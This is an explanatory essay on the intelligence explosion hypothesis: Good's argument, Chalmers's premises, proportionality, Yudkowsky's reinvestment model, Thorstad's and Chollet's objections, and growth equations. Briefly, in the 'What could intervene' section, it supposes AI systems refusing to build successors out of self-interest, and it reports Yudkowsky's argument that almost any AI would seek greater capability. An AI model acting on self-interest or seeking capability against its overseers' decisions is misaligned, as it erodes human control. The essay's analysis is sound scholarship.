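# The intelligence explosion hypothesis, and what can be predicted about it

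## What the hypothesis claims

The intelligence explosion hypothesis is the idea that AI systems able to improve AI could start a feedback loop that would carry machine intelligence far past the human level, possibly quickly. For decades it interested mainly a few mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction writers, but researchers at the largest AI companies now publish on it too. Many proponents also claim that people can foresee the general course of events, but not when the explosion will happen.

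The classic statement of the hypothesis is a paragraph in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on German naval ciphers during the Second World War. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design even better ones. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would never need to invent anything again, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Some later quotations drop this condition. The blog post *Good 1964* on flyingpenguin reprints the paragraph with Good's note on its origin,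 which lists talks in October 1962 and January 1963, a first draft in April 1963 and a slightly amended version in May 1964.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) traces Good's version of the hypothesis to 1959, and quotes Turing's 1951 expectation that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives the most concrete early account. Engineers would start by building a machine with the potential intelligence of a small lizard. They would then spend far more to build one that matched a human baby, and a little more again for a "baby Newton". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good expected an "explosive" development in science at that stage, far faster than any before it. He thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling,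 but that it more likely had none. An editor of the volume was less sure, and added that some scientific problems might remain unsolved for a very long time even with a very good artificial intelligence.

### How companies build AI models

Good imagined a machine that understands its own design and produces a better one. AI development today looks more like an industry releasing successive products, and "AI improving AI" mostly means that current products do a growing share of the work of making the next ones.

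A modern general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. During pre-training, a computer gives the network a stretch of text, has it guess what comes next, compares the guess with the real continuation, and adjusts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by having it attempt mathematics or programming problems and reinforcing whatever led to correct answers. Improvements in capability increasingly come from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

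The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI development as a series of overlapping stages that draw on data, labour and compute (computing power). The data are an immense number of examples, mostly from the internet, which developers clean and filter; people label some of them by hand. Companies need compute to train models, run them and test research ideas. They also need algorithms, the methods that turn data and compute into a capable model. Better algorithms reach the same performance with less compute, which researchers call algorithmic efficiency. By one measure, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

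Until recently, people did the work of building AI models. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, divides the work of building a leading model into engineering (writing code, running the infrastructure, overseeing training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting the results, deciding what to try next). AI systems now do a good part of both. As of May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic also gives each new model a small research task, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. Claude models made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025 and about 52 times faster in April 2026. Neither figure translates directly into faster AI progress, because lines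 of code measure quantity rather than quality and the research task is a toy problem. Favaro and Clark also report that large gaps persist in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

The "self" in self-improvement is AI as a line of products, and a company has to train and test each new model. Little of this involves a model rewriting itself as it runs. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research add to the effective research workforce. That workforce then produces better AI systems, which enlarge it again.

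The loop could run through chips as well as software. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a software loop from loops in chip technology (better chip designs) and chip production (more factories). If software improvements are enough on their own, the result is a software intelligence explosion. Slower kinds would also need AI to improve chip technology, or both chip technology and chip production. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, whereas new hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

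### Definitions that differ

Recursive self-improvement, in its broad sense, means AI systems helping to make better AI systems, which then contribute more. Cunningham and colleagues credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who extended Good's argument from 2001 onwards, with popularising the phrase, and say he plausibly coined it. Its usage has since drifted. In a note on that paper, researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, write that some people apply the phrase to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, others only to feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others only to full autonomy. Anthropic uses it in the last sense. Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and write that "we are not there yet". People who agree on all the facts about a laboratory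 can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. Cunningham (2026) records in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Clark has since used both a "maximalist" sense, in which an AI system builds its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI companies compounds.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) adopts a distinction between weak self-improvement, where a system gets better at its task within a fixed method and the gains shrink, and strong self-improvement, where it gets better at improving. It classifies virtually all current self-improving language models as weak. Good's argument requires strong self-improvement, though a company full of AI researchers could in principle achieve it even if no single model did.

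The hypothesis holds that an intelligence explosion would lead to superintelligence, a system far better than the best humans at practically all intellectual work. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Cunningham quotes, required it to be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, separated speed from quality. He called a mind of human type running much faster "weakly superhuman". Strong superhumanity would be something more, and Vinge doubted that speed could substitute for it, since a thousand years of a dog's thinking, run very fast, might not add up to any human insight.

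The term "intelligence explosion" has the widest range of meanings. Good meant a level of machine intelligence far above that of humans. Chan and colleagues, a group that includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, mean a speed of progress, with a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI advances into months or less. Cunningham and colleagues, who are economists, mean a growth curve on which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. A quantity follows such a curve if it doubles in one year, again in the next six months, then in three months, and so on, because it completes infinitely many doublings within two years. Ordinary exponential growth, with one doubling every year, never reaches infinity in finite time. Physical limits would stop any real machine from following such a curve to its end, so an explosion in this sense is a property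 of a model of AI progress.

The same economists use a less demanding term, self-sustaining acceleration, for AI progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing power. They distinguish this from the automation of research. Even if AI could do everything that human researchers do, at the same cost, progress could still slow down if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough. They therefore reject Good's claim that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion.

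Suppose AI progress ran at ten times its present speed for two years and then dropped back. Those two years would deliver twenty years of progress at the present speed. Chan and colleagues would call that an intelligence explosion, but Cunningham and colleagues would not, since nothing approaches infinity. Good's answer would depend on whether those twenty years of progress were enough to leave people far behind. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports a 2023 survey by the group AI Impacts that used another definition. The survey asked machine learning researchers about a feedback loop that makes *technological* progress more than ten times faster within less than five years, and 53% of respondents thought this at least 50% likely. A burst of progress confined to AI would not meet that definition, so the figure is little evidence of how likely an explosion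 is under the other definitions. Chan and colleagues' definition is the most practical for weighing evidence, because people could measure an acceleration of that size.

Takeoff is the period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, and writers call it fast or slow. Under a test proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and included in Cunningham's survey, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The word "slow" can mislead, because doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, which is several times the world economy's current rate and would be the fastest economic change in history.

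### Three ideas called "the singularity"

Popular writing often uses "the singularity" as another name for the intelligence explosion, which confuses largely unrelated claims. Yudkowsky's essay *Three Major Singularity Schools* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2007) separates these claims into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The school of accelerating change, whose best-known advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that technology helps people develop more technology, so change comes faster now than it did five hundred years ago. Its strong claim is that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, and that people can extend these curves to predict with fair precision when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

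Vinge's school is called the event horizon. Humans have always been the most intelligent creatures on the planet, so the school argues that a future with something more intelligent in it would differ in kind from the past. Its strong claim is that nobody can predict that future at all, because you would have to be as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it will do, just as you have to play chess as well as a chess computer to know where it will move. Vinge called the singularity "a point where our old models must be discarded".

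Good and Yudkowsky himself represent the third school, the intelligence explosion. Intelligence is the source of technology, so technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop. The strong claim is that this loop works like a nuclear chain reaction, with each improvement triggering, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process quickly reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it, though not necessarily along a smooth curve.

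Yudkowsky points out in his essay that the three core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, extending the historical trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of AI smarter than people, contradicts Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens after that arrival. It also contradicts the explosion thesis, because progress would depart from the old trend once faster minds were driving it.

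The schools also differ over what can be predicted. Kurzweil's method yields dates. Vinge also gave a date range, writing that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, but he described "an opaque wall across the future" beyond that point. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century but declined to guess how its successors would work: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Vinge and Good were thus more willing to give a date than to describe what would follow, while the reverse is true of many proponents today.

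### Possibility, date, speed and character

Whether an explosion is possible depends on the feedback loop, particularly whether each improvement in AI makes the next one come sooner or later. A person can answer that question without predicting when AI will be good enough to start the loop. Timeline forecasts give a year, or a spread of probabilities over years, for AI to reach a stated level. Takeoff speed is a separate question from both. Someone might expect AI to automate AI research by 2028 but run into diminishing returns straight away, while someone else expects the same automation in 2060 and superintelligence a month later. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that Christiano thinks runaway self-improvement is possible but a gradual ramp-up is more likely, a view about speed that is compatible with almost any date.

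Qualitative scenarios describe what would happen in an intelligence explosion, in what order and why, without depending on a date. In an example from Anthropic, Favaro and Clark sketch three undated futures: progress stalls while today's AI spreads through the economy; AI does most of the development work but people still set its direction; or AI systems build their successors and the supply of compute sets the pace. Scenarios often contain conditional forecasts ("if this happens, then that follows"), which can be right even if the condition is never met. Favaro and Clark write that even for a world of fully automated AI development, they cannot predict what it would mean for most people's daily lives.

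The claim about prediction is that the general direction can be predicted with confidence, but the date is in doubt. The Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote that it "doesn't know exactly when the intelligence explosion will occur". It added that it did not see its job as predicting whether the explosion would go well or badly, since nobody would have a reason to intervene if the outcome were already fixed. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, Hastings-Woodhouse likewise says of the date that "no one really knows". She argues that people can expect a superintelligence to outsmart them without knowing how, just as an ordinary chess player can expect to lose to Garry Kasparov without knowing how he would win. Some proponents distinguish easy calls from hard calls and count the date among the hard ones. Others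 do publish dates. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark puts the probability that some AI model will have trained its own successor from start to finish before 2029 at 60% or higher.

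## The argument for an explosion, premise by premise

Good took only a few sentences to get from an ultraintelligent machine to an intelligence explosion. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, filled in the steps and numbered them, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. Slightly simplified, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build human-level AI.
2. Human-level AI will lead to AI that is more intelligent than any human.
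3. AI that is more intelligent than any human will lead to superintelligence.
4. Nothing will stop these systems, or the people who build them, from using their ability to create further systems.
5. Therefore, there will be superintelligence.

Chalmers does not claim that the fourth premise is true. Instead, he adds "absent defeaters" to each of the other steps. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on research. He concludes that superintelligence will come unless a defeater prevents it.

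Chalmers also sets generous time limits. Human-level AI should arrive within centuries, and each of the next two steps should take decades at most. The argument mainly concerns how far machine intelligence will go, so it could succeed even if AI progress never became fast enough to fit years of advances into months. His separate reason to expect speed is that AI beyond the human level will probably run on hardware much faster than the brain.

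### Human-level AI and the step beyond it

Chalmers offers two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, which people will eventually be able to simulate closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and the simulation would be a human-level AI. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster.

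Critics including the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus have argued that no conventional computer program can reproduce human thought. Chalmers replies that engineers could instead build a machine that uses whatever physical processes the brain uses. Others, such as the philosopher John Searle, have argued that even a perfect imitation of a brain might understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, since a system that acted superintelligently would transform the world whether or not it understood anything.

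The evolution argument has a subtler problem, which Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom raised in a commentary on the paper. Intelligence may evolve on very few planets, but observers exist only on those planets. We might therefore learn little from its evolution on Earth about how hard it is to produce. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, which shares the original paper's main title, *The Singularity*, Chalmers thinks this raises enough doubt to give evolution a secondary role, and he rests the premise mainly on brain simulation.

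Chalmers's step from human-level AI to something better relies on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents cannot have cleverer children by getting better at reproducing. Simulating a brain more accurately would not make it cleverer either. Machine learning, which companies use to build AI today, is extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone who accepts human-level AI but rejects this second step would have to believe that humans happen to be at or near the limit of possible intelligence, or of what humans can create, though there is no known reason why evolution would have stopped just there.

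These two premises attracted much of the early resistance to the hypothesis. Now that AI writes most of the code at a company like Anthropic, the more important dispute is about the third premise.

### Why every step has to be big enough

The third premise is that AI slightly more intelligent than humans will lead to AI that is far more intelligent. Chalmers argues for it by repeating one step. Suppose the first AI beyond the human level is δ times as intelligent as its creator, where δ is, say, 1.1. Because it is a better designer than its creator, it should be able to build a successor at least δ times as intelligent as itself, and that successor can do the same. After n generations, intelligence is at least δⁿ times its starting level. If δ is 1.1, it takes 49 generations to pass a hundred times that level.

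This works only if an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for some kind of system that people can build, and for enough generations, perhaps a hundred, to reach superintelligence.

Without the thesis, progress can stall even if every designer builds a better one. Suppose the first designer builds a successor 10% more able than itself, that successor builds one 5% more able, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. The table compares this with a steady gain of 10%, with both sequences starting from an ability of 100.

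| Generation | Gain stays at 10% | Gain halves each time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 |
| 3 | 133.1 | 118.4 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 |

In the right-hand column, every machine designs a better one, without end, but none gets past about 121.4. The premise that each machine can design a better machine is therefore not enough for an explosion.

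If the gains shrink more slowly, ability may have no ceiling. Suppose the nth generation's gain were 10% divided by n, giving gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on. Ability would eventually pass any given level, but it would take more than 600 generations to double. Diminishing returns can therefore rule out an explosion in practice even when there is no upper limit on ability.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected to Chalmers's argument because a series of ever-smaller increases reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his definitions already require each generation to gain at least δ. That answers the formal objection, but it leaves open whether systems that meet the definition will ever exist. Chalmers agrees that this is the key issue and was mildly disappointed that none of his commentators focused on it.

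Even a steady gain may be undramatic. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) gives the example of a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially though nobody would call it a wealth explosion. A lot depends on generation time, the time between one AI system and the improved one that replaces it in research. If a generation took ten years, the 49 generations in the table would take almost five centuries. Chalmers also considers a case in which generations get shorter. Each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. Each generation then takes half as long as the last, so progress follows a curve that reaches infinity after four years. Faster designers could therefore matter a great deal even if the gain in intelligence per generation stayed the same.

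Chalmers offers only a little evidence for the proportionality thesis. He suggests that a small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person separated designing a computer from designing nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Critics can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. The example also confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything themselves. These criticisms seem correct, and they leave the proportionality thesis possible but largely unsupported.

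It is also unclear what scale the thesis refers to. If ability grows by a constant ratio on one scale, it grows by a constant amount on the logarithm of that scale, and each increase is proportionately smaller than the last. Chalmers therefore restricts the argument to scales that fit our intuitive idea of intelligence. He also gives a version that needs no measure of general intelligence. It assumes that some capacity, such as programming ability, amplifies itself and that the capacities people care about rise with it. They may not all rise, and Chalmers finds it more plausible that the ability to do science would than that the capacity to be happy would. In one example of abilities not rising together, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeds at coding but still has large gaps in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

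After one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher suggested a parody of Good's argument. A "superteacher" surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Since training teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would unquestionably be a "teaching explosion". Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. As Chalmers notes, a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the human brain has limited capacity. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so if Good's is more convincing, that must be because of facts about AI.

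### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treats an intelligence explosion as an investment problem. An AI, or a population of AIs, can use its thinking to develop better algorithms, faster hardware or the means to buy more computing power. These produce more thinking, which it can invest again. Yudkowsky asks how large the return on this cognitive reinvestment is.

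He illustrates it with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron that split a uranium atom led, on average, to 1.0006 further neutrons, so the radiation doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut the reactor down. It doubled this slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons appear after a delay, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the immediate neutrons alone had averaged 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction thus depends on both the return per neutron and the time each generation takes. Yudkowsky uses the reactor to distinguish three possible outcomes, not as evidence about AI.

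In an "intelligence fizzle", each linear gain in performance requires exponentially more computing power, so reinvestment soon produces little further improvement. In an "intelligence combustion", returns are just high enough to sustain growth, as in the world economy, and AI gradually speeds that growth up. In an "intelligence explosion", returns are high and reinvestment is fast, because an AI can rewrite its software or rent more computers without waiting for a new chip factory. Yudkowsky expects an explosion for several reasons, the most developed of which is the evolution of the human brain.

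Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. If each improvement in intelligence had been much harder than the last, the later stages of human evolution should have taken far longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and if anything it was quicker.

Yudkowsky finds further evidence in the brain's energy use, which is around 20% of the body's total. A mutation that lets a brain do the same thinking with less tissue can lead to either a smaller brain that uses less energy or a brain of the same size that does more thinking. If more thinking had brought sharply diminishing benefits, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient. They grew, so better neural "algorithms" must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile.

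Alternatively, returns may have fallen while natural selection for intelligence intensified enough to make up for it. Yudkowsky thinks the mathematics of evolution makes this unlikely. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has about a 2s chance of spreading through a population of size N, and needs about 2 ln(N)/s generations to do so. With an advantage of 3% and 500,000 individuals, that means a 6% chance and about 875 generations. If the benefit of each mutation had become very small, brain evolution would have almost stopped. He allows one exception, which is that small gains in intelligence may have had outsized effects on reproduction, for example because everyone wanted the cleverest mate.

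This is reasonable evidence against a fizzle just below the human level, but much weaker evidence about what happens above that level, which no species has reached. Early humans also never redesigned their own brains, so their evolution is evidence only of how hard it was for an outside process to improve intelligence, and doesn't show how well a system could improve itself. Yudkowsky argues that engineers should find the problem easier than evolution did because they can plan ahead, but he admits that the hard and easy stretches could come at different points for engineers. Much of the human advantage over chimpanzees may also come from language and shared knowledge, and a species can gain these for the first time only once. He replies that AI systems could copy themselves and exchange skills far more completely than people can. That may be true, but we can't estimate from the fossil record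 how much it would help.

Chess programs provide cleaner numbers. A fixed program given exponentially more computing power looks ahead only linearly further, and its rating rises only linearly on the Elo scale, where a given gap in points always means the same chance of winning. The returns to computing power alone therefore look too weak for an explosion, but the programs themselves also improved. Yudkowsky compares IBM's Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. A 500-point rating lead means winning about 95% of the available game points.

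The chess case shows that returns on better software can be good even when returns on hardware are poor, so judging the whole loop by hardware alone is a mistake. It doesn't show that AI can improve its own ability to build AI, because human programmers made the improvements and no chess program became better at writing chess programs. Yudkowsky lists other growth curves, from computer chips to scientific papers, and finds that they follow no single law. He therefore recommends modelling the causes of progress instead of picking a favourite curve and extending it to AI.

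### Growth that slows down

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the growth that proponents expect afterwards. The hypothesis, as he defines it, requires accelerating growth that continues until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He first argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and that a period of rapid growth is not enough. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and one famous model from 1960 implied that it would become infinite by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

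This is a good reason not to assume that a fast trend will continue, but how much evidence is needed depends on the claim. Thorstad notes that intelligence would grow a thousandfold in twenty years if it doubled every two years, but he considers that rate too slow for an explosion. It would be fast enough for Chalmers, whose argument allows decades for each step. The claim that years of AI progress could be compressed into months is also weaker than the claim that intelligence will grow by many orders of magnitude. Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence applies most strongly to Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18.

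In Bostrom's model, the rate at which AI improves is the effort that goes into improving it divided by "recalcitrance", which is how hard it is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, growth is exponential. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. His illustration is a system that doubles in capacity every 18 months under constant effort, roughly in line with past progress in chips and software. But the effort behind that progress was not constant. According to Thorstad, the research needed for each doubling of chip capacity rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. This implies that improvement became harder, whereas Bostrom assumes it becomes easier.

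Thorstad thinks this is normal, because ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. AI researchers might be faster or have better memories than human ones, but Thorstad argues that they would face the same shrinking supply of easy ideas.

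Thorstad is right that improvements become harder to find, but the best reply is that the number of researchers would also grow. Chips kept improving exponentially while each improvement became harder, because companies kept spending more on research. Yudkowsky points out that the power of Intel's processors doubled faster than the cost of developing them. In an intelligence explosion, AI progress would itself supply the extra researchers. The outcome then depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty.

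His next objection concerns bottlenecks. If you can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. Chip production, for example, depends on mines, factories and power stations, and it is hard to imagine all of them becoming thousands of times more efficient overnight. Yudkowsky responds that intelligent agents look for ways around obstacles, and that an AI would prefer software improvements to anything that involves waiting for a factory. But some slow experiments may be unavoidable. Even so, a bottleneck can limit an explosion without preventing it, since a tenfold speed-up of AI research as a whole would fit ten years of progress into one.

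Physical limits also mean that growth has to end somewhere. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing more of them together creates problems with heat. But human brains seem to be nowhere near the physical limits on thinking. Yudkowsky notes that neurons fire at most around 200 times a second, send signals at less than a millionth of the speed of light, and use about a million times the theoretical minimum of energy per operation. So there is plenty of room above the human level, though progress through it may not be easy.

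Finally, Thorstad doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources put into it. He cites research on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the modelling of oil reserves, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips increased by a factor of about 33 million between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

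That is a strong objection to treating computing power as a measure of intelligence. It is a weaker objection to the proportionality thesis, partly because whether progress is "linear" depends on the scale. Each extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds. Neither scale is the correct one for intelligence. The feedback loop depends on how much a better AI system speeds up the work on the next one, and a benchmark in chess or weather prediction does not measure that.

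### Can intelligence explode on its own?

François Chollet, an AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, made a more fundamental objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He argued that intelligence is not a property of a brain alone. It depends on a body, an environment, an upbringing and a culture, so nobody can make a mind arbitrarily intelligent just by improving its brain. Yudkowsky answered him point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the later name of the Singularity Institute.)

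Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains only a small selection of possible problems, because it is full of regularities. For example, a simple rule for predicting a coin gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. The rule is useless for a fair coin, but it learns any bias. A person can learn more, such as that heads and tails alternate. The person's method can reasonably be called more general, even though it would fail in some imaginable worlds, so the theorem does not rule out general intelligence in the real one.

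Chollet's point about environment is harder to dismiss. He observed that exceptionally intelligent people do not have proportionally exceptional power, and that no individual could design a human-level AI alone. That takes a civilisation, with its books, computers and millions of brains, and he expected AI systems to contribute to the same process. *The intelligence explosion revisited*, by Jebari and Lundborg (2018), draws a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, and "techne", a broader ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology.

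Yudkowsky replies that the differences between human brains are tiny compared with the possible differences between minds, so we can learn little about an AI from the careers of human geniuses. He also denies that civilisation always beats a single system. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program, learned by itself in three days to play far better than any human, although people had accumulated knowledge of the game over many generations. But Go is a favourable example, because it has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games inside a computer. An AI testing a new training method may have to run an expensive experiment and wait for the result.

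Chalmers has a simpler answer to objections about bodies and culture. If intelligence needs them, engineers can provide them by giving an AI a robot body or having it work among other intelligent systems. This might take more resources, but it does not block the argument. Chalmers's answer also fits current AI development, where the feedback loop runs through a whole company rather than a single brain. Chollet may therefore be right about what intelligence depends on but wrong that an explosion is impossible.

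Chollet's claim that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in AI design is quantitative. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but can't do physical experiments any faster. He guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of 50, which is far less than a thousand but still enormous. Neither he nor Chollet had measurements to support his claim.

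Chollet also claims that science progresses only linearly even though its resources grow exponentially. Yudkowsky broadly agrees about recent history but blames human bureaucracy, which he would not expect to slow a single AI in the same way. Thorstad's explanation, that the remaining ideas are harder to find, fits the same facts. The difference matters because AIs doing research could escape bureaucracy but would still face the difficulty of the problems.

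### What could intervene

Even if every step is technically possible, an explosion won't happen unless people or AI systems take those steps. Chalmers calls the things that could prevent this "defeaters", and divides them into unfavourable situations, such as disasters and shortages of resources, and a lack of motivation. People might decide not to build more intelligent AI, or might prevent others from doing so. AI systems might also refuse to create their successors, perhaps because they realise that it is not in their interest. Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind, but far from certain. When he discussed the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would probably not stop the research, for fear that another country would get there first.

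Yudkowsky prefers to set these possibilities aside at first and ask how fast an AI could improve if it tried, since nobody would need to prevent an explosion that would die out on its own. He also argues that an AI with almost any set of goals would want to become more capable, because greater ability helps with most goals. That makes an AI less likely to be reluctant to improve itself by default, though designers could try to build in that reluctance. Whether governments or companies will hold back is a separate question that depends more on politics than on the returns on research.

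### What the argument leaves to measurement

Arithmetic can settle part of the dispute without data. If a capacity increases itself by at least a fixed percentage in every generation, for enough generations, and nothing intervenes, it will reach any finite level. But Good was wrong to say "unquestionably", since the designers in the table can keep building better designers for ever without reaching 122. Physical limits, bottlenecks and scarcer ideas do not show that an explosion is impossible either. They imply that growth will slow down eventually, but not that it will do so near the human level.

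The rest depends on quantities that nobody can work out by reasoning alone: how much each generation of AI contributes to the next, how quickly that contribution shrinks as ideas get harder to find, how long a generation takes, and how much of the work has to wait for experiments or hardware. Chalmers concluded that there was at least a prima facie case for an explosion, while Thorstad concluded that nobody should place much confidence in one. They disagree largely about what to believe before anyone has measured these quantities.

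## When a feedback loop accelerates and when it fades

Chalmers and Thorstad disagreed about whether each improvement in AI would make the next one arrive sooner or take longer. Researchers who model AI progress usually express this question as a short equation that covers cases from a steady gain per generation to one that shrinks to nothing. Most of the algebra comes from the economics of innovation, and its terms are quantities people can at least try to measure.

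### One equation, three kinds of growth

Let A stand for the quality of AI software on some scale, and dA/dt for the speed at which it improves. The simplest model of a feedback loop is

dA/dt = kA^p

Here k is a positive constant that sets the pace, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly A affects its own growth. If p is 0, better AI doesn't speed up AI progress, and A rises by the same amount every year. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the speed at which it grows, which is ordinary exponential growth. If p is 2, doubling A quadruples that speed.

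The cases are easiest to compare by how long each doubling of A takes. When A doubles, its speed is multiplied by 2^p, but the next doubling requires twice as large an increase, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 times | 1,023 years |
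| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 75 years |
| 1 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.39 | 0.76 times | 3.9 years |
| 2 | 0.5 times | just under 2 years |

When p is below 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth slows. When p is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last by a fixed ratio, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. This is what Cunningham and colleagues mean by an explosion. On a graph, the curve climbs towards a vertical asymptote, a line it never crosses. Mathematicians call this a singularity, a much narrower meaning than the word has in popular writing. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026) treats it as a sign that the equation must stop describing reality before the date of the asymptote.

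### What determines the exponent

Most recent models start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ (lambda) is the return to more labour, so if λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Jones assumed that λ was 1 or less, because researchers working on the same problems at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how fast new ideas get harder to find. With the number of researchers fixed, each doubling of A divides its percentage growth rate by 2^β.

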